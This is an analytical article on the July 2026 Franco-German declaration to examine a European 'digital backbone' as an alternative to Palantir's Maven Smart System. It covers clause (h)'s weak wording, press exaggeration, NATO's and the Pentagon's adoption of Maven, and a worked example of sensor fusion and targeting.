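# The Franco-German Plan of July 2026 for a European Alternative to Palantir's Military AI Software

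## Palantir, military data software and the road to July 2026

On Friday 17 July 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, met near Cologne, first at Nörvenich air base and then at Augustusburg Palace in the town of Brühl. One sentence in the day's agreements said that France and Germany would examine a shared "digital backbone" for defence and consider Arcadia, a command system that the French armed forces are developing, along with comparable German products. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, published the next day by the technology news site TNW, went further and described this as a pledge to develop an alternative to the military software of Palantir, an American company. NATO had bought that software, the Maven Smart System, in 2025.

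### What the software is for

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, make decisions and give orders. A C2 system can be as simple as a map table and a field telephone. But satellites, radars, drones, electronic sensors and individual soldiers now supply far more data than any commander can read, as TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (2026) explains, so the software that combines the data largely determines what a commander sees.

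This combining is called sensor data fusion. Suppose a radar and a drone camera each report a vehicle near the same bridge. The software first converts both reports to the same clock and map coordinates. The next step, working out whether the reports describe one vehicle or two, is the hard one. The radar measures position and speed while the camera records appearance, so there may be little to compare. If the software matches both reports to one vehicle, it merges the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor.

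In the textbook method, each sensor's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error. If the radar is usually off by 100 metres and the drone by 50, the weights are 1/10,000 and 1/2,500, so the drone counts for 80 per cent of the merged position and the radar for 20. The merged position has a typical error of about 45 metres, slightly better than the drone alone. This arithmetic holds only if the two errors are independent and there is only one vehicle. If there are two, the method produces a precise-looking position between them, where there may be no vehicle.

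A battlefield data platform is software that gathers data from many sensors and databases into one picture and helps staff plan and choose targets. Besides sensor reports, it may hold the positions of friendly units, ammunition stock levels and older intelligence files, and it needs rules about who may see which of them. According to TNW, NATO bought Maven for targeting, situational awareness (knowing what is where, and what it is doing) and operational planning. The platform is only one part of command and control, so a new one has to fit the officers, their procedures and the radios that carry their orders.

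That fitting creates lock-in, the cost and delay that keep a customer with a supplier it would prefer to leave. Lock-in builds up as staff learn one set of screens, technicians write connections to other systems, and years of records accumulate in one company's format. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reports that alliance personnel began training on Maven in August 2025. By June 2026, according to Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the Maven task force at NATO's military headquarters, the software already worked with more than ten other NATO systems. Any successor would need its own courses and its own connections to those systems. A French or German platform could become just as hard to leave, since lock-in does not depend on the supplier's nationality.

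### Palantir, Gotham and Maven

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and others in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel believed that American agencies might have prevented the attacks if they had shared their data better. *Palantir wants to ‘defend the West,’ but the West is wary*, a profile of the company from June 2026, traces the product to PayPal's fraud detection software, which would now search intelligence files for signs of a threat. The company is named after the seeing-stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Karp, who knew Thiel from Stanford Law School and holds a German doctorate in philosophy, became chief executive with no background in engineering.

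Palantir's first customers came from US intelligence and the military. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, began investing in 2005, and US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan soon used the software. Palantir has worked for administrations of both parties, and has won more than $2.7 billion in US defence contracts since 2008. Its revenue from the entire US government, including civilian agencies, was $687 million in the first quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Palantir's most disputed work in the US is for one of those civilian agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations.

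Two Palantir products, Gotham and the Maven Smart System, are relevant to the European story, though news reports tend to treat "Palantir's software" as a single product. Gotham, the older of the two, is used by analysts, chiefly in intelligence services and police forces. It joins records from separate databases and lets analysts follow links between people, telephone numbers, vehicles, addresses and events, typically to find out such things as who else has used a certain phone. The Maven Smart System is for military headquarters, where staff are more likely to ask what is at a certain map reference and which unit could strike it. Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to targeting. Palantir took over that work in 2019, after Google had abandoned it under pressure from its employees. The US military has since used Maven to help identify targets in the US-Israeli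 war on Iran.

In May 2026, German media reported that the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), Germany's domestic intelligence service, had chosen the French company ChapsVision over Palantir to supply analysis software similar to Gotham. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) notes that neither the BfV nor ChapsVision has confirmed this. On 16 June, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would stop working with Palantir. ChapsVision's ArgonOS is to replace Palantir's software. Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026) links the timing to Washington's decision the week before to cut off users outside the United States from Fable, a powerful model from the American AI company Anthropic.

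TNW's statement in July that both countries had "already dropped Palantir for ChapsVision" was therefore true of France but only reported of Germany, where the reporting described the choice of a supplier and did not mention the end of an existing contract. Neither decision concerned Maven, the product with which Arcadia competes. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, separately excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud, the computing infrastructure on which military software runs. Inside Telecom's *France Builds Decentralized AI Mesh to Survive US CLOUD ACT Chokehold* dates this to late April or early May, but the site is not a strong source, so the date should be treated as approximate.

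### Two councils, two texts

Two Franco-German bodies met on 17 July. The Defence and Security Council, which the two countries added to their 1963 friendship treaty in 1988, brings together the president, the chancellor and their foreign and defence ministers. The Ministerial Council, which dates from 2003, is a joint meeting of the two governments and covers nearly everything else. According to *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, Macron and Merz first chaired the defence council in a maintenance hangar at Nörvenich, with Rafale and Eurofighter jets on either side, and the 26th Ministerial Council followed at Augustusburg Palace.

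Each body issued its own conclusions. Those of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) have six headings, ranging from nuclear strategy to Lebanon. The digital backbone is the last of eight lettered items on armaments and military capabilities, after items such as a tank programme, missile defence and military satellites. It was a secondary matter that day. France had just deployed nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft to the German base, and Germany agreed to contribute conventional forces to a French nuclear exercise.

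Relations were also strained before the talks. Only weeks earlier, the two countries had scrapped their joint fighter jet, the centrepiece of the Future Combat Air System, because of rivalries between their industries (Loeve and Rinke, 2026, *Franco-German defense cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet*). The defence council's text offers a more modest project in that field, a common standard that would allow different European countries' aircraft and drones to work together.

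The conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026), which deal with the economy, the European Union and society, also contain a passage on digital sovereignty. Here the term means a state's ability to use, change, protect and replace its digital systems without permission from another state or a company. The passage covers civilian matters such as AI research, data centres and coming EU legislation, and Arcadia does not appear in it. It refers to the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, a largely corporate event that Germany and France organised in Berlin on 18 November 2025. *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025) reports that the German software maker SAP and the French cloud provider Bleu signed a promise there to help each other in a crisis, for instance if a cyberattack paralysed the cloud.

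Press accounts understandably confuse the two texts, which carry the same date and come from meetings held a short drive apart. Euronews' *France and Germany to take part in joint military nuclear exercise* (2026) has Merz welcoming Macron to Nörvenich air base for the Ministerial Council, which in fact met in Brühl. The heading of the ministerial text, "Augustusburg", does little to clarify the location, since a town of that name lies at the other end of Germany, in Saxony. Both texts also use the word "backbone", but for different projects. In the ministerial text, "data backbone" refers to IRIS², a planned European network of roughly 300 satellites.

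The Ministerial Council's text has its own list of AI commitments, with next steps and, in one case, a deadline at the end of the summer. Readers who treat the two documents as one may attribute plans for civilian technology to the military project.

### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

- 2025: NATO buys Palantir's Maven Smart System, and its personnel begin training in August.
- 18 November 2025: Germany and France hold the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin.
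- Late April or early May 2026: The Bundeswehr excludes Palantir from its cloud procurement.
- Mid-May 2026: German media report that the BfV has chosen ChapsVision over Palantir.
- 8–26 June 2026: NATO holds its interoperability exercise CWIX in Poland, where France had arranged to try out Arcadia with allies.
- 16 June 2026: The French prime minister announces that the DGSI will stop working with Palantir.
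- 17 July 2026: The Defence and Security Council adopts the digital backbone clause at Nörvenich, and the Ministerial Council meets in Brühl.
- 3 September 2026: Politico reports on internal German government notes that are wary of Arcadia.
- 10 September 2026: The Bundeswehr is reviewing 30 company offers and plans to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).
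- 29 September 2026: France presents Arcadia to the press, with entry into service no earlier than the end of 2027, as reported by Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*.
- Second week of November 2026: Helsing, a German defence company, presents a military intelligence system named Clarity.
- 16 November 2026: Reuters reports a German shortlist without Palantir and a French plan for a working version of Arcadia by mid-2027, in the summary given by InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026).
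- 28 November 2026: The magazine WirtschaftsWoche reports that the arms maker Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom are developing a rival platform for operators of critical infrastructure, a product nobody has yet seen, as the blog post *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026) points out.
- 1 December 2026: Karp has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, reports Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*.

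## What the declaration commits the two governments to

The conclusions that the Franco-German Defence and Security Council adopted at Nörvenich cover the digital backbone in a single sentence, clause (h). In it, the two countries state that they "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" for the purpose of data sovereignty. They are to consider security, AI and cloud products from both countries, such as Arcadia and "comparable German solutions". The clause requires them to examine the idea, but not to build anything, adopt Arcadia or stop using Maven.

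Even the duty to examine is political, not legal. The document is titled "Conclusion" and lacks the provisions on ratification and entry into force expected in a treaty. A government that ignored clause (h) would annoy its partner, but the partner could not enforce the clause in court.

### Clause (h), phrase by phrase

The stated purpose is "to foster data sovereignty", which the governments do not define. They had agreed on a joint paper about digital sovereignty a month earlier, on 17 June, but it does not deal with defence and national security, which "call for a specific, tailored framework", according to the disclaimer in the version from Germany's digital ministry, BMDS (2026). No such framework accompanies clause (h). A German official could consider the purpose fulfilled once the software runs on German servers, while a French colleague might insist on removing every American component.

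The operative phrase is "will examine the development of". The word "will" makes this a promise, but the governments could examine the idea, decide against it and still have kept their word. There is no deadline, so nobody can show at any given moment that they have broken the promise. The German version, Bundesregierung's *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), has "den Aufbau … prüfen". *Aufbau* means building or setting up, slightly more concrete than "development", but *prüfen* means to examine or check. Berlin labels this version a courtesy translation, so it could hardly add an obligation, but it does show that the English wording is not a softened form of a firmer German promise.

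It is also unclear what the two countries would examine. In computing, a backbone is ordinarily the shared part of a network, to which separate systems connect. If clause (h) uses the word in that sense, France and Germany could agree on common data formats, access rules and cloud links, while French headquarters used Arcadia and German ones used something else. The clause could also describe a joint battlefield data platform, with one set of screens and planning tools for both armies, which would be a much larger project. The meaning of "European" is unclear too. The governments intend to work with Britain on long-range missiles and to admit further partners to their early-warning project, but they have written nothing about who else might join the backbone.

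The phrase "taking into consideration" requires the examiners to look at products from both countries but leaves them free to reject them all. It does not expressly exclude American products, though the words "European sovereign" make it hard to imagine one being chosen.

The clause names only one product, Arcadia, as an example ("e.g. the French ARCADIA solution"), which was a modest success for Paris. The phrase "as well as comparable German solutions" gives German products the same standing without identifying any, and the clause does not define "comparable", which might refer to function, maturity or price. In its September article, TNW called this wording "diplomacy rather than a decision" and described three outcomes as still possible. Arcadia could become one component of a wider European system, a French contribution could run beside German technology, or Germany could build a national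 platform that only exchanges data with its neighbours. All three would be compatible with clause (h), and internal notes leaked that month suggest that Berlin wants to keep the last one open.

### Studying, defining, doing

The other lettered items in the same list help show how firm a commitment "examine" implies, because the governments chose different verbs for different projects. The table lists the commitments from loosest to firmest.

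| Project | English text | German translation | What the governments owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence (e) | "explore cooperation" | *sondieren* | Talks about possible joint work |
| Long-range missiles (d) | "assess cooperation opportunities" | *prüfen* | A judgement on where to cooperate |
| Digital backbone (h) | "examine the development" | *prüfen* | A judgement on whether and how to develop it |
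| MGCS tank project (c) | "investigate", then bring to "a proof-of-concept state" | *prüfen*, then *zur Proof-of-Concept-Reife führen* | Research and a demonstration that the approach can work |
| Common combat standard for aircraft and drones (a) | "define" | *definieren* | An agreed standard |
| JEWEL early warning (g) | "continue the implementation" | *Umsetzung fortsetzen* | Further work on a project already under way |

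The order of the first three rows is only a rough guide, because "assess", "examine" and "investigate" all become *prüfen* in German, which loses most of the distinction between them. The backbone is arguably a little more concrete than the missile work, since the governments are examining the development of a particular thing and not just "opportunities", but it still belongs with the studies.

The commitment on the tank project uses the same German verb but ranks higher because the governments promised a result. The Main Ground Combat System (MGCS) is to include a research programme on how crewed and uncrewed tracked vehicles can fight together, and the two countries must bring the approach to proof of concept. If no demonstration takes place, their failure will be visible. Clause (h) promises no comparable result. The governments go further on the combat standard, which they will both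 define and support with a new system. They "will develop a secure framework" with an open architecture and shared interfaces for exchanging information. This is close to what a military data backbone might need, but it applies to air systems.

The declaration's firmest commitment is to JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout). *Results of the Franco-German Summit* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, explains that JEWEL is meant to warn of ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The governments had already decided to proceed with it, and in July they only had to confirm that decision.

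Firm wording does not guarantee that a project will be carried out as planned, however. MGCS began as a plan for a joint tank. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, expects the two countries to abandon the shared vehicle (*Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning*, 2026). They have agreed instead to work on eight areas of technology, including sensors and gun systems, which each country can fit into its own tanks. If a flagship project can be cut back that far, a promise to examine something could produce very little.

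### What the text leaves out

Clause (h) has no budget, date, lead body or contract. None of the eight lettered items has a budget or a completion date, so their absence from clause (h) is weak evidence about the backbone in particular.

The lack of a definition for the backbone is more significant, because the governments were specific elsewhere in the list. They gave a range of 2,500 kilometres for the missiles and named ArianeGroup as a company whose capabilities they would examine. They did not settle what the backbone should do or who should use it.

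The declaration does not mention Palantir or Maven. Its closest reference is a general aim, in an earlier passage on Europe's defence industry, to "reduce our strategic dependencies", and the governments do not say whom they depend on. They had obvious diplomatic reasons to leave out the names, since both belong to an alliance that uses Maven, and they may still have had Palantir in mind. But no one can cite the text as a decision to replace the company's software.

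The examination could move forward through one channel in the conclusions, a regular dialogue that the governments set up directly after clause (h). It brings together Germany's state secretary for armament and innovation and the head of France's arms procurement agency, the *délégué général pour l'armement*. The two countries will take turns hosting. The officials are to discuss all relevant matters of joint armament and defence innovation within an existing body, the Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee. They are well suited to advancing the examination because they oversee what their forces buy. But the dialogue covers every joint project, the backbone is not a fixed item on its agenda, and the officials have no instruction to report on it. OSW describes the consultations as annual, but the wording in the conclusions is only "regular".

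The civilian arrangements are more definite. BMDS has a Franco-German body, the Zukunftswerk, to follow up on the Ministerial Council's digital decisions. Its first tasks include a joint catalogue of sovereign digital products. This work is based on the June paper, which does not cover defence.

### How an examination became a pledge

The press versions were much bolder. TNW wrote of a "pledge to build" and called Arcadia "the starting point". The news aggregator PULSE grouped coverage by Politico and DW under the heading *France, Germany vow to develop Palantir rival* (2026). In Taiwan, TechNews' headline, *法德聯手打造軍用 AI 系統，正面挑戰 Palantir* (2026), said that France and Germany were joining forces to build a military AI system, but the summary below it said they had promised to *study* building one. TNW's article has the same inconsistency, as its first paragraph uses the word "examine".

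Reporters had good grounds for bringing Palantir into the story, because France was asking Germany to consider Arcadia, which French officials had presented as an alternative to Palantir's Maven. General Patrick Justel, the French army's deputy chief of staff, called it "our answer to Maven" before the summer, according to FIE UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, which gives the remark in Spanish. In June the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that Arcadia would be an interoperable alternative to Maven, according to TNW.

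The best official support comes from a press release the German defence ministry (BMVg) issued the same day, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026). It replaces the vague "backbone" with an AI-supported European data analysis platform that would fuse information from drones, satellites and radars. This is close to a description of Maven. It is also narrower than clause (h), since it omits cloud services and data-centric security.

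Yet the ministry kept the original verb, saying that Germany and France are examining (*prüfen*) the development of such a platform. Its press office was not simply being cautious, because it strengthened the wording on tanks, saying the two countries "will develop" a technology that the conclusions only commit them to investigate and bring to proof of concept. The press therefore had a basis for reporting on a European counterpart to Maven, but not for writing that the two countries "pledge to build" or "vow to develop" one.

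The description of Arcadia as a "starting point" has even less support. Arcadia is one example of the products that the examiners must consider, which also include unnamed German ones. A headline faithful to both official texts would have been something like "France and Germany to study shared military data platform".

The leaders did not treat the backbone as the day's main news either. Bundesregierung's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026), the German government's summary of their press conference, lists integrated air defence, stand-off weapons and the tank maker KNDS as areas for closer defence cooperation, but not the backbone. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026) describes Merz and Macron as outlining "a list of objectives", a phrase that fits clause (h) better than "pledge".

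### From an examination to a working system

An examination would have to pass through several further stages before any headquarters could use the result. In a joint armament project these would normally be:

1. A study mandate, in which the two defence ministries appoint the examiners, set their question and fix a date for the answer. The ministries would have to decide here whether they want shared infrastructure or a complete platform.
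2. An agreed requirement. Military staff write down what the system must do, for instance which sensors it must read and what must keep working when a headquarters loses its connection to the data centre.
3. A budget line in each country, for which both parliaments have to vote the money.
4. A contract with a named supplier, a price, delivery dates and terms on who may inspect and change the code.
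5. A fielded system, which trained staff use in their daily work and not only in an exercise.

The two governments may well disagree at the second stage. OSW reports that Berlin accuses Paris of favouring French technology and operational requirements, while Paris resents German purchases made without consultation, such as the Arrow 3 missile defence system. Both complaints could also apply to software. Reaching the fourth stage would not guarantee success either. The joint fighter had contracts for its early development but still failed because Airbus and Dassault could not agree.

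European money might ease the third stage, but the first attempt to obtain it failed. TNW reports from the leaked notes that the European Commission refused to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest, though France may apply again when the project is more mature.

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published a study mandate, a requirement or a budget for the backbone, though officials could have started a study without announcing it. Arcadia was due to come up in talks between Merz and his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, in mid-September, but no joint decision seems to have been made public since. In October the chief of the French defence staff argued that mastery of data would be central to sovereignty, and that one could rely on neither China nor the United States for it. The article that quotes him, Boursorama's *IA de défense*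 (2026), presents Arcadia in its headline as something France wants to create. A month later, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve et al., 2026) still described Europe's defence ministries as looking for ways to limit their dependence.

Under the 1988 protocol the Defence and Security Council should meet twice a year, but from 2008 it met at most once a year. If that continues, the next meeting, where the leaders could press the matter themselves, will probably come after the French presidential election of 2027. OSW points out that a new president could withdraw from most of the commitments in the July declaration, and that the National Rally, whose candidate might win, opposes joint defence initiatives. Clause (h) would be especially easy to leave because there is no contract to cancel.

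Meanwhile, both countries are moving faster on their own. Lausson reports that Arcadia is due to enter service no earlier than the end of 2027, and the Bundeswehr plans to introduce its own alternative to Palantir in 2027. If both systems are in use before the joint examination produces a result, each country will already have started to become locked into its own. A single Franco-German platform would then be harder to justify, and the more modest kind of backbone, a set of links between the two national systems, would become the likelier outcome.

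## How Maven turns data into military decisions

Any successor to Maven that France and Germany build, together or separately, will have to take over a long series of tasks, many of them clerical. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and only 3 per cent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Cukor and describes how analysts worked from several disconnected systems and even from printouts.

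### From raw data to objects

Maven first connects to sources of data. In 2024, the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Typical sources are drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, and many supply data in formats that other systems cannot read.

The software then translates the records into a common data model, which Palantir calls an ontology. Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, describes it as a database of objects, properties and links. A vehicle is an object, its speed is a property, and a link might connect the vehicle to video of it. If one radar reports speed in knots and another in metres per second, under different field names, the software converts both to the same property in the same unit. A planner can then ask for every vehicle moving towards a bridge without knowing which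 sensor detected each one.

Images need an extra step because the objects in them aren't labelled. Computer-vision models, trained on labelled pictures, search satellite images and live drone video for objects of interest. Maven puts a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The military uses these models because there are too many images for analysts to review on their own. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. But the models make mistakes, and whoever sets their sensitivity has to choose between missing more vehicles and raising more false alarms.

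### One truck or several?

The next step, and the hard part of sensor data fusion, is deciding which reports describe the same object. The following example is invented, including all its numbers, and uses a standard textbook method, which may differ from Palantir's.

At 10:00 a satellite photographs a truck on a straight road, 1,000 metres east of a village. At 10:04 a radar picks up contact A, 3,500 metres east of the village and moving east at 10 metres per second. At 10:05 a drone films a truck 4,020 metres east of the village. The radar's measurements have a typical error of 100 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, and the drone's have a typical error of 50 metres in position.

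To compare the radar contact with the video, the software moves contact A forward by one minute. It should have travelled 600 metres, which puts it at 4,100 metres, 80 metres from the truck in the video. Whether 80 metres is a lot depends on the errors. The uncertain speed adds 30 metres of error over 60 seconds, and independent errors combine by their squares:

√(100² + 30² + 50²) ≈ 116 metres

The gap is therefore about 0.7 times the combined error. A common rule is to treat a match as possible if this ratio is below 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, two reports of the same vehicle will pass the test 99.7 per cent of the time.

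Other vehicles can pass this test too. Suppose the radar also has a contact B, with an expected position of 4,300 metres at 10:05. B is 280 metres from the filmed truck, or 2.4 times the combined error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of each match is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance divided by the combined error. This gives 0.79 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is about 15 times as likely. If the filmed truck must be one of the two, the probability that it is A is about 94 per cent. But radar can lose a vehicle behind trees or buildings, so the drone may have filmed a truck that the radar did not detect. The more often that happens, the lower the probability for A.

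The satellite image is harder to match because a still picture does not show speed. If the photographed truck has averaged 10 metres per second since 10:00, it should now be at 4,000 metres, very close to the other reports. But its average speed could easily have been 1.5 metres per second higher or lower, which would put it 450 metres ahead of or behind that point after five minutes, and much of the traffic on that stretch of road would fit within that range.

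Say that five vehicles, including the truck in the video, fit equally well. On position alone, the chance that the satellite photographed that truck is one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. The software can then compare appearance, and both images show six wheels and a canvas cover. Suppose two images look this similar 80 per cent of the time when they show the same vehicle, and 10 per cent of the time when they do not. The resemblance is then eight times as likely if the match is real, which raises the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of 67 per cent.

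A sensible system would merge contact A with the video but keep the satellite image as a possible link for an analyst to check. The merged position is about 4,035 metres, with a typical error of 45 metres. The result is a track, a record of one object's position and movement, which the software extends as new reports arrive. A wrong merger can do great harm. If the software merged a satellite image of an army truck with drone video of a farmer's truck, it would label the farmer's truck as military, and officers would see a single symbol on the map with no sign of the doubt.

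### From a track to a strike

Maven shows tracks on a shared map, alongside friendly forces and civilian populations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the next steps in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), users can turn something on the map into a "detection" with a few mouse clicks. The detection enters a workflow, a set sequence of steps for handling a possible target. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could strike it. Users compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result through the same sensors.

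In the truck example, the fastest option might be a rocket launcher that needs four minutes. By then the truck would have driven another 2,400 metres, so rockets aimed at its present position would hit an empty road. An armed drone that takes ten minutes ranks lower on speed, but it may be the better choice because it can follow the truck.

The targeting data also has to reach the unit that will fire. The Pentagon describes an exercise in late 2025 in which a rocket artillery unit received this data through Maven while practising rapid deployment from a transport aircraft.

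In NATO's version of Maven, a country can tag an image "not for targeting", which keeps it out of the targeting workflows, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If the satellite image of the truck had such a tag, officers could still work with the radar and drone track, but they would lose one way of checking it.

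### What language models add

Maven can do all of this without a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models let staff question the data in ordinary language, such as by asking which trucks have crossed a bridge three nights running. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for analysing documents that users upload and another for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. Maven also includes a policy library, which runs on a language model, for deciding what the US may share with its allies. This use may be important because such decisions are notoriously slow.

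An assistant that works from incorrect tracks will repeat their errors and can add its own. If the software has merged two trucks into one, a fluent answer about "the truck" will make the error harder to notice.

The Pentagon has replaced the language model in Maven once. Anthropic's Claude did this work on classified networks until the company insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused the terms and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational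 impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down any difficulty, but a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), also describes the Pentagon's move to other models.

### NATO's purchase

NATO signed its contract for Maven on 25 March 2025. The software was for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, at Mons in Belgium. The procurement took six months from the outline of the requirement and was one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA). NATO did not disclose the price (Breaking Defense, 2025).

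Maven then spread gradually. A NATO admiral told Janes, a defence publisher, that it was installed at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, but that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The training that began in August 2025 included an event for selected staff at the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Norway, which directs NATO exercises. A rapid deployment corps in Italy completed a course in January 2026 (NRDC-ITA (2026)).

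On 22 June 2026 NATO's Maven system reached "full technical operational capability", and the alliance's security board has cleared it for NATO's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) says the milestone "paves the way" for wider use in the subordinate headquarters of Allied Command Operations. Some reports dropped the word "technical", which could suggest that every headquarters already has Maven. By mid-2026 NATO's version had more than 10,000 users, according to Colonel David, the head of its Maven task force.

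### The Pentagon makes Maven permanent

The American commitment is much larger. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, calling it "as permanent a position as a program can get". The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the transition is complete.

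The first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 financial year it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

Every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government (*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). These figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. At that rate, the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 by January 2026. The Marine Corps has since widened access, from 1 October,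 to authorised staff at every level of the commands covered (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

### How fast, and how accurate?

The best-known comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. However, this compares an exercise with a real war, and better drones, communications and weapons may also explain part of the hundredfold difference in staff.

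The study described the ultimate goal as making 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

More recently, CSIS reports, Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Both figures count strikes, which also depend on the number of aircraft, the supply of munitions and the target lists drawn up before the war. There was no similar campaign without Maven to compare them with.

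Estimates of Maven's own contribution vary widely. In a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, an anonymous NGA official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, which would make targeting 50 times faster overall. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a cut from 4,000 hours of work to four, a factor of 1,000. The two may have had different tasks in mind, but neither figure comes with a published method. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of how the corps uses one of Maven's targeting tools, reports that the time needed to handle a target fell "from days to minutes". These estimates all come from Palantir, its customers or the officials who ran the programme.

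Maven's speed is also easier to advertise than its accuracy. In older tests it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside desert terrain. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to the current system. The wartime totals do not measure its accuracy either, because they do not show how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified.

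NATO has offered less evidence. The German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre said that Maven had automated "scripting and opposition forces responses" in an exercise that ended in May 2026, meaning that it helped write the events of the exercise and the moves of the imaginary enemy. This use does not test how well Maven finds real targets.

The Pentagon's decision to make Maven a programme of record may lead to better evidence. Feinberg promised in his memo that the status will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but the public will benefit only if the Pentagon publishes the results.

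### How customers become locked in

Language models are relatively easy to replace in Maven because the software only sends them text and data and receives an answer. The common data model is much harder to replace because everything else depends on it.

A headquarters that wanted to move the truck's track from Maven to Arcadia could probably export the position and the video without much trouble. But the track is also linked to the radar contact that the software accepted and the one it rejected, to the analyst who checked the satellite image, and to the rule on who may see the track. If Arcadia's data model has no equivalent for one of these links, engineers must either build one or lose the information. They would face the same problem with ammunition stocks, friendly units and every other kind of object. David emphasises that NATO owns its data, which gives it the right to take the data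 away, but engineers would still have to fit the data to Arcadia's model.

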